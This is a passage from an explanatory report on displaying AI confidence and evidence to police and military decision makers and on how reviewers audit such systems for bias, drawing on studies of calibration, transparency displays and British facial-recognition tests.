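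Explanations can also help people learn. If a system explains a pattern that officers have overlooked, they may be able to use it in later cases. But Berger and colleagues note that late or unreliable feedback makes learning harder, and both problems are common in policing and war. Officers may therefore learn more from old cases with known outcomes than from their daily work.

Investigators, auditors and courts may need explanations too. They usually have more time than the officer who made the decision, so a long or technical explanation can still be useful to them, but it must be faithful because they need to find out what produced the recommendation. A police force or army could store such explanations for later review without showing them to the officer who is deciding, for whom they might only make the recommendation more persuasive.

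## How should confidence and evidence be displayed?

An officer who can't verify a recommendation in time may still be able to judge how much to rely on it if the display shows how likely it is to be right and where the evidence came from. Many systems report a confidence score, their own estimate of that likelihood. The score helps only if it is accurate and could change what the officer does.

### When is a confidence score calibrated?

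A score is calibrated if recommendations with a stated confidence of 60% are right 60% of the time, and likewise at every other level. Testers check this by grouping recommendations by score and counting how many in each group were right. Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft (2024), in *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*, used a simulated adviser that was calibrated by design. The table compares it with an invented, overconfident one.

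| Stated confidence | Calibrated adviser | Overconfident adviser |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | right in 30 of 50 cases (60%) | right in 25 of 50 cases (50%) |
| 90% | right in 45 of 50 cases (90%) | right in 35 of 50 cases (70%) |

The overconfident adviser's scores are 10 points too high in the first row and 20 in the second, an average of 15. Testers call this average, weighted by the number of cases in each row, the expected calibration error.

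A low calibration error isn't enough to make a confidence score useful. The calibrated adviser was right in 75 of 100 cases, so it would still have been calibrated if it had stated 75% every time, but nobody could have used the score to tell its good advice from its bad advice. Some scores, such as the similarity scores in face search, are not probabilities.

### Why calibration can fail in a new city

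Suppose testers show an object-labelling system 500 military and 500 civilian vehicles. It labels 180 of the military vehicles and 20 of the civilian ones "military, 90% confident". The 90% score is perfectly calibrated, because 180 of those 200 labels, or 90%, are right.

An army then uses the system in a city where only 50 of every 1,000 vehicles are military. If the system labels each kind of vehicle at the same rate as in testing, it gives the label to 18 of the 50 military vehicles (36%) and 38 of the 950 civilian ones (4%). Only 18 of the 56 labels, or 32%, are right, but the screen still shows 90%. If wrongly accepting a label is four times as bad as wrongly rejecting one, as assumed earlier, an operator should accept a label only if it is more than 80% likely to be right. An operator who relies on the displayed figure would therefore accept labels that should be rejected.

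When only the mix of vehicles has changed, anyone who knows the new mix can correct the score:

new odds of being right = old odds × (odds that a vehicle is military here ÷ the same odds in testing)

= 9 × (50/950 ÷ 1) = 0.47, which is a probability of 32%.

Other changes are harder to correct. Dust, a different camera angle, enemy disguises, or a type of pickup truck that both fighters and farmers drive can change which vehicles get the label. The rates of 36% and 4% then no longer hold, and testers have to measure them again using local vehicles whose identity is known. That may be impossible at the start of a war.

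### When does a score change the decision?

Even a calibrated score may not change the best decision. For example, an operator might rely on the calibrated adviser above and have no way to check its advice. The table shows the penalty points from 100 recommendations, with one point for each correct recommendation rejected.

| Policy | A wrong acceptance costs 1 | A wrong acceptance costs 4 |
|---|---|---|
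| Accept everything | 25 | 100 |
| Reject everything | 75 | 75 |
| Accept only at 90% confidence | 35 | 50 |

If accepting a wrong recommendation and rejecting a right one carry the same penalty, the operator should accept every recommendation and ignore the score, because even the doubtful ones are more likely to be right than wrong. If accepting a wrong one carries four times the penalty, using the score cuts the lowest achievable penalty from 75 points to 50. Designers therefore need to know which decision a score is supposed to change before they display it.

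Knowing the aid's reliability helped users in an experiment on combat identification aids, which query a target's transponder to prevent soldiers from firing on their own side. These aids can confirm a friend but not an enemy, because an "unknown" target might be a civilian or a friend with a broken transponder. In *Trust and Reliance on an Automated Combat Identification System* (2009), Wang, Jamieson and Hollands had 24 people use a simulated aid whose reliability varied, and told half of them how reliable it was. Those who were told adjusted their threshold for firing more appropriately as the reliability changed.

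McGuirl and Sarter (2006), in *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids*, tested whether confidence information that changes with the situation works better than information about the aid in general. Thirty instructor pilots each flew 28 simulated approaches with an aid that helped them detect and handle ice on the aircraft. Half knew only the aid's overall reliability, while the others saw continual updates of its confidence. The second group had significantly fewer stalls caused by ice and estimated the aid's accuracy more precisely. They were also more likely to reverse their first response to the ice when that response didn't work.

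The updates had a drawback. Tatasciore and colleagues note that many of these pilots reported rejecting all low-confidence advice, including advice that was right. Whether that was a bad policy depends on what "low" meant. In a choice between two options, advice that is 40% likely to be right usually deserves rejection, but advice that is 60% likely to be right often doesn't.

Confidence labels did not reliably change overall accuracy, decision time, workload or trust in the 2024 experiment by Tatasciore and colleagues. In it, 131 students chose which of two uninhabited vehicles to send on each of 200 missions, with advice from a "Recommender" that was right 75% of the time. For 67 of the students, the Recommender also labelled its advice "highly" or "somewhat" confident, and these students learned beforehand that the labels meant 90% and 60%.

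Students responded to the confidence labels. On the simpler of two displays, they accepted 89% of right recommendations and rejected 62% of wrong ones when the Recommender was labeled highly confident, compared with 85% and 74% when it was labeled somewhat confident. A calibrated score should have this effect, making people more willing to accept a recommendation when confidence is higher.

One reason the labels didn't help is that the students had little to gain from them. They could check the advice against a map, and their sensitivity (d′) was about 1.8. Under signal detection theory, an ideal decision maker with that d′ would be right about 85% of the time without the labels and 87% with them, and an experiment of this size could easily miss a gain of two percentage points.

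The students also moved their threshold too little. Out of 50 highly confident recommendations on the simpler display, the average student rejected about five of the 45 right ones and accepted about two of the five wrong ones. That made about 43 correct decisions, compared with 45 if they had accepted every recommendation. If both kinds of error are equally serious, the students would have done slightly better by relying on this advice more, even though their readiness to accept confident mistakes looks like over-reliance.

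*Trust and Calibration in AI-Mediated Decision Support Under Conditions of Risk* (Fike, Wang and Bashir, 2026) recommends calibrated confidence displays but also calls for experiments that compare them with other designs. None of the six studies it reviewed formally analysed whether people's reliance tracked the system's performance. In one, people relied on the AI only a little less after seeing it err, although their stated trust fell further.

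### How much detail should an operator see?

Chen, Boyce and colleagues (2014), in *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency*, a US Army Research Laboratory report, proposed a model that sorts the information a system can display into three levels:

1. what the system is doing, including its goals and its current plan
2. why, including its reasoning and the constraints it considered
3. what it expects to happen, including the chance of success and any uncertainty.

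A route planner might display "northern road" at the first level, "the southern bridge is too weak" at the second, and "70% chance of arriving by noon" at the third.

Mercado and colleagues (2016), in *Intelligent Agent Transparency In Human-Agent Teaming For Multi-Uxv Management*, tested these levels with participants who directed several unmanned vehicles. Software recommended a first and a second plan for each mission. Its first choice was wrong in three of every eight missions because it had not considered information the participants had, such as the commander's intent. Participants were best at following right advice and rejecting wrong advice when they saw all three levels, and they were no slower and reported no more workload. The extra detail probably helped because seeing the software's reasons let participants spot what it had missed. But each participant saw only three wrong recommendations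 per level, so the study measured their ability to reject wrong advice only coarsely.

*Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness* (2018) reviews this experiment and a replication by Stowers and colleagues, in which the most detailed display again produced the best decisions but slowed people down. It also cites a study by Helldin and colleagues in which information about sensor accuracy and uncertainty improved target classification but slowed decisions and increased workload.

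The students in the 2024 experiment also saw two displays. The simpler one showed how the Recommender weighted speed, fuel use and the risk of discovery. The fuller one added graphs of how it had scored each vehicle. Among students without confidence labels, the graphs raised the share of right recommendations accepted from 85% to 91% and cut the average time for a correct decision from 11.9 to 10.7 seconds. The students' d′, a measure of how well they told right recommendations from wrong ones, also rose, so they were not just accepting recommendations more readily. They rejected almost the same share of wrong recommendations with both displays, 72% with the simpler one and 73% with the fuller one.

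The graphs contained the evidence students needed to catch more mistakes. For instance, if the Recommender had overlooked rain on a vehicle's route, the rain symbol was missing from its graph. But students could notice this only by comparing the graph with the map, which is much harder than seeing a highlighted path run through a wall.

These students had also chosen the right vehicle 84% of the time in 20 practice missions without any advice. Based on the published rates, they were right about 82% of the time with the Recommender and the simpler display, and about 86% with the fuller one. The comparison is loose because the practice missions came first. Still, the Recommender was less accurate than the students, and it seems to have helped them only when they could see its reasoning.

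A later experiment by the same research group, reported in *Adaptable Automation Transparency* (Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues, 2025), found that the fuller display made decisions faster but, unlike before, no more accurate. When the group combined this result with its earlier ones, the fuller display still improved accuracy, decision time, workload and trust.

| Study | Effect of more detail on decisions | Effect on decision time |
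|---|---|---|
| Mercado and colleagues | better | no increase |
| Stowers and colleagues | better | slower |
| Helldin and colleagues | better | slower |
| Tatasciore and colleagues (2024) | more right advice accepted, no more wrong advice caught | faster |
| Tatasciore and colleagues (2025) | no better | faster |

The effect on time probably depends on whether the detail replaces work the operator would otherwise do. A graph that spares the operator part of a calculation reduces that work, but a sentence about uncertainty adds reading.

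More detail can also make decisions worse. In an experiment described in the 2018 review, participants guided a convoy while software called RoboLeader recommended route changes. Some saw only the recommendation, some also saw a reason such as "Dense Fog ahead", and some saw the reason with the age of the report, as in "Dense Fog ahead, 1 hour". The reason alone improved route choices and made people less complacent. Adding the age of the report undid the improvement, and people chose worse routes while reporting more trust. The review suggests that they didn't know how to interpret the time. An hour-old report might mean that the fog had lifted or settled in.

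In a second experiment, participants also had information about the alternative route. The reasons then helped little and seemed to harm people who scored high on a questionnaire about their tendency to be complacent.

Detail may also help only when it comes with a recommendation. In *Deciphering Automation Transparency*, Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues expected extra information to help most when people had to decide without a recommendation. People seemed to study the information more closely in that case, but it improved their decisions only when they also had a recommendation.

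### Explanations behind a button

One way to avoid clutter is to hide the detail until someone asks for it. Tatasciore and colleagues tested this by letting students choose between a simpler and a fuller display on each mission. The students chose the fuller display 41% of the time, and more often when a mission seemed difficult, but not when a mistake would cost them more money. Their decisions were no better than with a fixed display. If officers behave the same way, an explanation hidden behind a button could go unread when an error would do the most harm.

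In *AI Trust and Alignment in High-Stakes Decision-Making Environments*, Smith, Bedoya and colleagues (2025) compared hidden, visible and absent explanations in a DARPA-funded pilot study. They had 263 civilians without medical training decide which casualties to treat in text scenarios. The participants then read a simulated decision maker's choices in similar scenarios and rated their trust in it.

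Whether the simulated decision maker agreed with the participant had the clearest effect on trust. In the group with hidden explanations, the odds of a higher trust rating were 1.87 times as high when it had made the same choice as the participant as when it had made the opposite choice. When it had made the opposite choice, the odds were 0.94 times as high with the explanation shown by default as with it hidden, and 0.64 times as high with no explanation. Neither of these last two differences was statistically significant, and the plausible ranges are wide (roughly 0.54 to 1.63 and 0.38 to 1.08).

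In Smith and colleagues' regression, having no explanation instead of a hidden one lowered the odds of a higher rating by an estimated 36% when participants disagreed with the decision and by about 10% when they agreed, though chance could account for the difference. These estimates point the opposite way from the paper's conclusion that explanations mattered most to participants who already agreed. The study measured trust, not the quality of decisions, so it can't show which arrangement an army should choose.

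### Words or numbers?

Intelligence analysts usually express probability in words. In 1951 an American intelligence estimate called an attack on Yugoslavia a "serious possibility". Sherman Kent of the CIA later asked the colleagues who had agreed on this phrase what odds they had in mind, and their answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

To prevent such misunderstandings, the American and British intelligence communities each adopted an official scale.

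| United States | Range | United Kingdom | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost no chance | 1–5% | Remote chance | 0–5% |
| Very unlikely | 5–20% | Highly unlikely | 10–20% |
| Unlikely | 20–45% | Unlikely | 25–35% |
| Roughly even chance | 45–55% | Realistic possibility | 40–50% |
| Likely | 55–80% | Likely or probable | 55–75% |
| Very likely | 80–95% | Highly likely | 80–90% |
| Almost certain | 95–99% | Almost certain | 95–100% |

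Readers don't reliably follow these definitions. In *Verbal Probabilities* (2019), Wintle, Fraser and colleagues tested the American scale on 924 people online. With no guidance, 32% of their interpretations matched the official ranges, compared with 66% when the range appeared in brackets after each phrase. Neither a table that opened with a click nor a note that appeared when readers pointed at the phrase substantially improved the results.

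Even readers who know what range each verbal term covers may need a numerical probability. If a wrong strike is nine times as bad as a missed one, the threshold for accepting a recommendation to strike is 90%. "Very likely" covers everything from 80% to 95%, so it doesn't show whether the recommendation meets that threshold. But "87.3%" looks precise even if the system's calibration error is 15 points, so a range such as "75–90%, based on tests in another city" would better reflect the uncertainty.

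The word "confidence" can also cause confusion. In American intelligence reports, "likelihood" means how probable an event is, and "confidence" means how good the basis for the judgement is. An analyst can judge with low confidence that an attack is very likely. A machine's confidence score is a likelihood in this sense, so an analyst who reads "90% confidence" may think the sources are strong when the system hasn't assessed them.

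*AI and Strategic Decision-Making* (2024), from the Alan Turing Institute's Centre for Emerging Technology and Security, recommends standard wording for the limitations of AI-enriched intelligence. It also recommends a layered presentation, in which the assessment stays readable for non-specialists and technical information is available on request. Layering is sensible for background material, but people often don't open optional information, so any figure that could change the decision belongs in the assessment itself.

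### Fluent and confident prose

A language model's answer can sound certain without stating a probability. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2025), Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues found that people overestimated the accuracy of models' answers when they read the models' usual explanations. Longer explanations made people more confident even when the answers were no more accurate. After the researchers reworded the explanations to reflect the model's internal confidence, people became better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

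How an AI words its uncertainty also matters. In *"I'm Not Sure, But..."* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024), 404 people answered medical questions, some with the help of a fictional AI search engine. When the search engine expressed uncertainty in the first person, people agreed with it less and answered more accurately. Impersonal phrases such as "It's not clear, but" had a weaker effect that was not statistically significant.

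An intelligence summary would normally use impersonal wording, so its caveats might have little influence on the reader. Caveats also have to vary with the model's uncertainty. Repeating the same caution in every paragraph can make readers warier in general, but it can't help them find the paragraph that is wrong.

### Many items from one source

An analyst who distrusts a system's confidence score and written explanation may rely on the amount of evidence instead, which can also mislead. Andrew Moore, US Central Command's AI adviser, has warned that a system asked to support a suspicion can return thousands of items that seem to corroborate it.

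Many of the items of evidence may have the same origin. Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 10% chance that a building contains weapons. An informant then reports that it does, and such a report is three times as likely if the weapons are there as if they aren't. The odds rise from 1:9 to 3:9, which is a probability of 25%. The effect of further reports depends on where they come from.

| Reports of weapons | Probability if each has an independent source | Probability if all repeat the same informant |
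|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 25% |
| 2 | 50% | 25% |
| 3 | 75% | 25% |
| 5 | 96% | 25% |

Five agencies may each have filed one informant's claim in their own words. A language model that cites all five reports would pass an ordinary check of its references, because each report does support the statement. The analyst would also have to trace where each agency got its information to find out that all five reports rest on one source.

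Sources that are only partly dependent add less than they seem to as well. If an analyst averages n estimates whose errors have a correlation of r with one another, they are worth only

n ÷ [1 + (n − 1) × r]

independent estimates. With a correlation of 0.2, ten estimates are worth 3.6 independent ones and a thousand are worth 5.0. Any number of further estimates of this kind would add almost nothing.

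The request can also produce misleading evidence. A system might hold 100,000 records of one man's calls, messages and movements. If 2% of them fit a description of contact with militants by coincidence, perhaps because militants buy food at his shop, a search for such contact returns 2,000 items about an innocent man. The analyst needs to know how many items the same search returns for shopkeepers whom nobody suspects. If the usual number is about 1,900, then 2,000 is hardly evidence. A search for items that support the suspicion also leaves out those that contradict it.

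A display could therefore group items by original source and put the number of sources ahead of the number of items. It could mark machine-written summaries, so that an earlier AI assessment isn't mistaken for new evidence. It could also show contradictory items and what the same search finds for comparable people. The age and origin of each item matter too, but the RoboLeader experiment is a reason to explain them rather than just display them. For example, "Fog reported an hour ago; fog here usually clears within 30 minutes" is more useful to a convoy commander than "1 hour".

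## How do specialist reviewers test a system for bias?

Even a well-designed display can't show an officer that a system makes more mistakes with one group of people than with another, because the pattern appears only across hundreds of cases with known answers. Finding it is a job for specialist reviewers: auditors, testers, forensic examiners and ethics panels who examine a system apart from its daily users. By bias they mean a systematic difference in how a system treats groups, such as a higher rate of false matches for women than for men. (In the earlier discussion of signal detection theory, the word meant a person's general willingness to follow advice.)

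### Where bias enters

In a 2024 background paper for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), Blanchard and Bruun name three broad sources of bias in military AI: society, data processing and algorithm development, and how people use the system. Bias in police software comes from the same three sources.

Society's biases enter a system mostly through records. Police files contain only the crimes that officers discovered or somebody reported, so a heavily patrolled district has more recorded crime than a rarely patrolled one where just as much crime occurs.

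Developers add to the problem when they train software on a proxy for what they want to predict. Software meant to predict crime often learns to predict arrests, because the files record arrests. Suppose such software flags 100 people in each of two groups, and 60 in each group go on to commit an offence. The flags are equally accurate for both groups, but police arrest 40 of the 60 offenders in the first group, whose neighbourhood they patrol heavily, and only 20 of the 60 in the second. A reviewer who treats arrests as crimes will find that 40% of the flags were right in the first group and 20% in the second, and may conclude that the software is unfair to the second group. Flagging fewer people in the second group to correct this would leave the heavily patrolled group with an even larger share of police attention.

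A targeting system can have the same flaw if it learns from analysts' past judgments about who was a fighter. It will reproduce those judgments, including any habit the analysts had of treating young men as fighters by default.

Unrepresentative training images are another source of bias. A model that learned from few Black women's faces may give high similarity scores to photographs of two different Black women. A threshold that works well for white men will then let through many false matches for Black women.

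Using a system can also bias the data it relies on. Suppose two districts each have 100 offences a month. Police record 40% of offences in a district without extra patrols and 60% in one with them, and the software sends the extra patrols to whichever district has more recorded crime. In the first month, before any extra patrols, police happen to record 42 offences in one district and 38 in the other. The patrols go to the first district and stay there. After a year, police have recorded 702 offences in the first district and 478 in the other, although each had 1,200.

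The software's forecast that the first district would record more crime has also come true every month, so a reviewer who tests it against recorded crime will find it accurate. The effect is weaker for offences that victims usually report themselves, such as car theft. Extra patrols may also deter some crime, which would narrow the gap.

### What a reviewer does

A thorough review has five steps:

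1. Define the groups and the harms. A false "fighter" label can kill a civilian, whereas software that estimates which villages need food does most harm when it misses one. Blanchard and Bruun mention both uses.
2. Find out the right answers from a source that doesn't depend on the system or on the records it learned from.
3. Compare each kind of error across the groups, and across combinations of them. An average for all women can hide a high error rate for Black women.
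4. Test at the threshold that users will actually apply, with a similar database and similar images.
5. Repeat the test after every update and whenever the system moves to a new setting.

For face search, the American standards institute NIST describes a simple way to measure false positives. Testers search for people they know are not in the database and count the searches that return anyone at or above the threshold.

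The last step matters because a test's results apply only to the version tested. The software that British police use to search their national database dates from 2020. Its vendor, Cognitec, told Biometric Update that later versions have much less bias (*UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software*). That may be true, but police would need a new test before relying on that claim.

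Reviewers also need enough cases. If a system makes no errors in 300 independent trials, the reviewer can be 95% confident that its error rate is below 1%, because a system with a 1% error rate would have only about a 5% chance of making no errors (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). More generally, after n trials without an error, the 95% upper limit on the error rate is about 3 ÷ n. If one error occurs, the reviewer needs about 475 trials to support the same 1% limit.

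These numbers apply to each group separately, so a reviewer needs 1,800 trials without an error to establish a 1% limit for men and women in three ethnic groups. Only trials with innocent people or civilian objects count toward a false positive rate.

### Why two kinds of fairness conflict

Suppose software predicts violence in two groups of 1,000 people. In group A, 30% will be violent, and in group B, 10%. In both groups, 60% of the people the software flags are later violent (its precision), and it fails to flag 30% of those who are later violent (its miss rate).

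| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Later violent | 300 | 100 |
| Flagged and later violent | 210 | 70 |
| Flagged but not violent | 140 | 47 |
| Precision | 210 of 350 = 60% | 70 of 117 = 60% |
| False positive rate | 140 of 700 = 20% | 47 of 900 = 5% |

A peaceful person in group A is about four times as likely to be flagged as a peaceful person in group B, even though a flag is equally reliable in both groups. The reason is arithmetic. With a base rate b (the share who will be violent), precision p and miss rate m, the software correctly flags a share b × (1 − m) of the group. For every correct flag there are (1 − p) ÷ p wrong ones. Dividing the wrong flags by the share of peaceful people, 1 − b, gives

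false positive rate = [b ÷ (1 − b)] × [(1 − p) ÷ p] × (1 − m).

Suppose the software's flags are correct equally often for both groups, and it misses the same share of the people it should flag in each. If the share of people who should be flagged differs between the groups, the false positive rates must differ too. The only exceptions are software that never flags anyone wrongly and software that never flags anyone correctly.

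Equalising the false positive rates creates a different unfairness. For group B to have a false positive rate of 20% and the same miss rate, the software would have to flag 180 of its peaceful members. Precision for group B would then fall to 70 out of 250, or 28%, and an officer who treated flags from both groups alike would be wrong far more often about those in group B.

This conflict led to a dispute over COMPAS, software that American courts use to score defendants' risk of reoffending. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that COMPAS wrongly rated Black defendants as high risk nearly twice as often as white defendants. The developer, Northpointe, replied that a high score was about equally reliable for both groups. Both claims can be true because the recorded rates of reoffending differed between the groups.

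Which measure to use depends on who bears the harm. An officer deciding how to respond to a flag needs to know the precision, while the false positive rate is a peaceful person's chance of being wrongly flagged. Reviewers should also ask whether the difference in base rates is real. If the rates come from arrest records, part of the difference may reflect where police patrol, and then even the precision figures are unreliable.

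### The test of British police face search

The British Home Office commissioned a test of the national police database's face search in winter 2023 and published the results in December 2025. *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) reports the test, which was run by the National Physical Laboratory, the country's measurement institute. The laboratory used the Cognitec software to search for 401 volunteers, who were actors, extras and police cadets, among about 180,000 custody photographs, with equal numbers of Asian, Black and white men and women. In 3,513 searches the volunteer was in the database, and in 3,914 the laboratory had left them out.

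With no threshold, the software ranked the right person first in 3,510 of the 3,513 searches, with almost no difference between groups. A reviewer who ran only these searches would have missed the differences that appeared when the volunteer was not in the database.

| Threshold | Right person found | False positives, all | Black women | Black men | Asian women | Asian men | White women | White men |
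|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.85 | 97.4% | 0.2% | 1.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.80 | 99.0% | 2.7% | 9.9% | 0.4% | 3.0% | 5.3% | 0.1% | 0.0% |
| 0.75 | 99.5% | 13.1% | 38.5% | 6.2% | 20.9% | 15.8% | 3.2% | 1.6% |
| 0.70 | 99.8% | 32.6% | 71.6% | 26.8% | 48.0% | 38.6% | 14.9% | 8.4% |

At a threshold of 0.80, false positives were nearly 100 times as common for Black women as for white women. The difference is well established, but the size of the ratio is uncertain because the published standard error suggests that all the false positives for white people at that threshold came from one volunteer. One more or one fewer such volunteer would have changed the ratio enormously. Ratios can also obscure how many people are affected. At 0.70, the rate for Black women is only about five times that for white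 women, but the gap is 57 percentage points, compared with 10 at 0.80.

A stricter match threshold can also reverse which group is at a disadvantage. At a threshold of 0.90, there were no false positives, but the software found 98% of the Asian volunteers in the database, 91% of the white volunteers and 87% of the Black volunteers.

False positives harm people in the database who resemble the suspect, usually people of the same sex and ethnicity, so who is harmed depends partly on whom police search for. The laboratory recalculated its results at a threshold of 0.70 as if the people searched for had the same demographic mix as people arrested nationally. Black women make up about 1% of those arrests but would be 9% of the top-ranked false candidates, while white men make up 69% of the arrests but would be 29% of those candidates. Without a threshold, the mix of candidates would be closer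 to the mix of people arrested. The laboratory concludes that the mix of people searched for can matter more than the algorithm's own bias.

### The dispute over the threshold

Police chiefs knew about the bias long before the public did. Wilding and Boffey, in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, report that the chiefs learned of it in September 2024. The National Police Chiefs' Council then raised the threshold, and the share of searches that returned a possible match fell from 56% to 14%. Forces complained that they were losing leads, and the council reversed the change the following month. (Biometric Update's *UK police don’t know how much retrospective facial recognition helps* instead places both the announcement and the reversal in November 2024, citing a later inspection.)

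Whether the reversal was justified depends largely on how many of the lost leads were real, and nobody has published that number. On the laboratory's photographs, raising the threshold from 0.70 to 0.90 would have lost only about 8% of true matches. If the same were true of police photographs, true matches would account for only about 1.2 of the 42 percentage points by which the share fell, and about 97% of the searches that stopped returning a match would have been returning only the wrong people. But the laboratory used clear photographs, while police often search with blurred surveillance stills. The right person tends to score lower on those, so the higher threshold probably removed many true matches as well. The council could find out by rerunning, at both thresholds, old searches in which other evidence later confirmed or ruled out the match.

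The Home Office and the council refuse to say which threshold police use now. The Home Office's *Summary* (2025) states that, at the operational setting, the software returns the right person in over 99% of searches if that person is in the database. In the laboratory's results, the software reaches that rate only at thresholds of about 0.80 or lower, where the false positive rate for Black women is around 10% or more. The Home Office says the software is more likely to include some groups wrongly "in a limited set of circumstances".

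False positives may be more common in practice, because the police database has about 19 million photographs, roughly 100 times as many as the test. Biometric Update's *Evaluations of Corsight live facial recognition follow Essex Police pause* describes a separate test of software for Essex Police, in which the laboratory found about ten times as many false positives with a list ten times as long. If the same proportion held here, the overall false positive rate at a threshold of 0.85 would rise from 0.2% to about 20%. This is only a rough guide, because the real database has a different mix of people.

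Police chiefs had known about the bias for more than a year before the data protection regulator, the ICO, heard of it. In *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025), the ICO's deputy commissioner called it "disappointing" that nobody had told the regulator earlier, despite its regular contact with the Home Office and police. The laboratory had full use of the software, but the bodies it reported to decided who else learned the results.

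Outside inspectors could not establish whether the bias had contributed to any wrongful arrests. The police's own checks would not have helped much. Forces must audit 1% of their face-search records, but LBC's *Police custody photos wrongly kept in facial recognition searches, watchdog warns* reports that only 12 did so, ten of which audited more than required. Seven had not appointed an auditor, two had auditors who could not open the database, and 22 submitted incomplete figures or none.

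### A replacement with a perfect score

The Home Office responded by buying new software from the company Idemia. In the National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Idemia Facial Recognition Algorithm* (2025), the software made no errors on the same photographs at thresholds between 3052 and 3981 (each product has its own scale). Differences between groups appeared outside that range. At a threshold of 7727, the software found 95.3% of the Black men in the database and 90.2% of the Black women.

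Sixty of the volunteers were Black women, with about ten photographs each. If every search were independent, the lack of errors would put the upper limit on their false positive rate at about 0.5%. But searches using photographs of the same woman tend to succeed or fail together. Counting each woman as one trial raises the limit to 5%, and the right figure lies between the two. The thresholds also came from the same photographs on which the software then scored perfectly. A fairer test would use new volunteers, poorer images and a much larger database.

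The new software is still likely to be an improvement, because Cognitec's software had no threshold at which it found everyone without making false matches. But inspectors found in 2026 that the police were still waiting for it.

### Two reviews of one system

Essex Police used different software, made by Corsight, for live facial recognition, in which cameras compare passers-by with a watchlist. The force first justified its threshold with results from another company's algorithm. It later commissioned independent tests from the National Physical Laboratory and the University of Cambridge, and the results came out in March 2026.

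| | National Physical Laboratory | Cambridge |
|---|---|---|
| People on the watchlist whom the system identified | 89% | 50.7% |
| Difference by ethnicity | Black men 94%, white men 86%; not statistically significant | Black participants significantly more likely to be identified |

Both tests used the same threshold. According to Computer Weekly's *Essex Police halts live facial recognition over bias and accuracy risks*, the Cambridge researchers also found that the system identified men more often than women.

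The results on ethnicity conflict less than they seem to. If the laboratory's volunteers were the same 401 people as before, with each counted once, the 8-point gap between Black and white men has a 95% interval from about −2 to +18 points, which is compatible with either no difference or a large one. The laboratory counts a system as equitable if the differences between groups are not statistically significant, so a system can pass more easily when fewer volunteers are tested. A better approach would be to set the largest acceptable gap in advance and test enough volunteers to rule out a bigger one.

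The gap also concerns correct identifications, which means that a Black offender on the watchlist was more likely to be caught than a white one. It doesn't mean that the cameras wrongly flagged more Black people. Whether the gap is unfair depends partly on who gets onto the watchlist, which an error rate doesn't measure. Essex Police had paused the cameras by then, and said it was working with Corsight to change the software and with its own staff on procedures.

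### Inspectors general and an ethics committee

Predictive policing is harder to test this way because it has no equivalent of a volunteer whose identity the tester knows. Reviewers have instead examined records and rules. In 2019 the inspector general of the Los Angeles Police Commission, which oversees the city's police, used the department's internal records to review two programmes: LASER, which identified "chronic offenders" for extra attention, and PredPol, which forecast where crime would occur.

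The inspector general found that police had chosen people for the chronic-offender list inconsistently, and that nearly half of those listed had one or no arrests for violent crime. Records of the time officers spent in PredPol's forecast areas were too unreliable to show whether the software reduced crime. The police suspended the list during the review. They ended LASER in 2019 and, citing budget cuts, ended PredPol in 2020.

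In January 2020, Chicago's inspector general published a review of software that scored people's risk of being involved in a shooting, as victim or attacker. Police had scored about 400,000 people. The inspector general had access to the department's documents and staff, and found that the scores were unreliable, officers were poorly trained in using them, and the department had weak controls on who could see them. An arrest could also count against someone even if it didn't lead to a conviction. The police had closed the programme in November 2019.

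Both reviews found serious problems without needing to compare error rates by race. If the selection rules vary from one police station to another, or an arrest counts as proof of guilt, there is little point in computing a precise false positive rate from the results.

In the West Midlands of England, an independent ethics committee reviews projects before the police use them. The police and the region's elected commissioner set it up in 2019. Its members include lawyers, academics and community representatives. They read proposals, question the force's data scientists and publish their advice, but they don't usually test the software themselves. In 2020 developers told the committee that a coding error had greatly inflated the accuracy of a system for predicting serious violence. The committee advised against going ahead, and the police did not adopt the system.

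The committee could act before anyone was harmed, whereas the American inspectors general examined programmes that had run for years. But the committee depended on the developers to find and admit the error, and the police do not have to follow its advice.

### Why military systems are harder to review

In January 2024 the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office opened a "bias bounty", which paid members of the public for finding biased answers from a chatbot. Participants worked with an openly available language model, so they needed no security clearance, but they learned little about the systems soldiers use. The Pentagon has released few details of what the participants found.

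The office also ran a pilot of red-teaming, which means deliberately trying to make a system fail. More than 200 clinicians and health analysts tested three language models on summarising medical notes and answering medical questions. They reported over 800 possible weaknesses and biases, which the Pentagon said it would use to build tests for future products.

Red-teaming can reveal problems that nobody thought to measure, but it doesn't show how common they are, because participants search for failures instead of sampling ordinary cases. The 800 reports could come from a model that fails often or from persistent testers. Neither pilot tested a system that nominates targets.

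Bias in targeting is a legal as well as a moral problem, because the law of armed conflict requires forces to distinguish civilians from fighters and to take constant care to spare civilians. Bruun and Bo (2025), in *Constant care must be taken to address bias in military AI*, argue that governments often mention bias in military AI but rarely discuss in depth how it causes harm. Their work for SIPRI covers both autonomous weapons and decision-support systems used for targeting.

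Secrecy limits who can do such a review. The British face-search results reached the public late, but outsiders can now check the laboratory's arithmetic and criticise its test. An army may let only staff with security clearance see a targeting system's training data, threshold and errors, since an enemy could use that information to avoid detection. Independent reviewers could get security clearance, but few others could check their work.

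Reviewers also have few correct answers to check the system against. A volunteer can confirm that a face match is wrong, but after a strike the attacker may never learn who was in the building. If the force assumes that the dead were fighters unless somebody proves otherwise, the system's false positive rate will look lower than it is. Errors among the targets that officers rejected are just as hard to find, because nobody investigates those targets further. Staged exercises provide known answers, but actors in a training village may not behave like civilians in a war.

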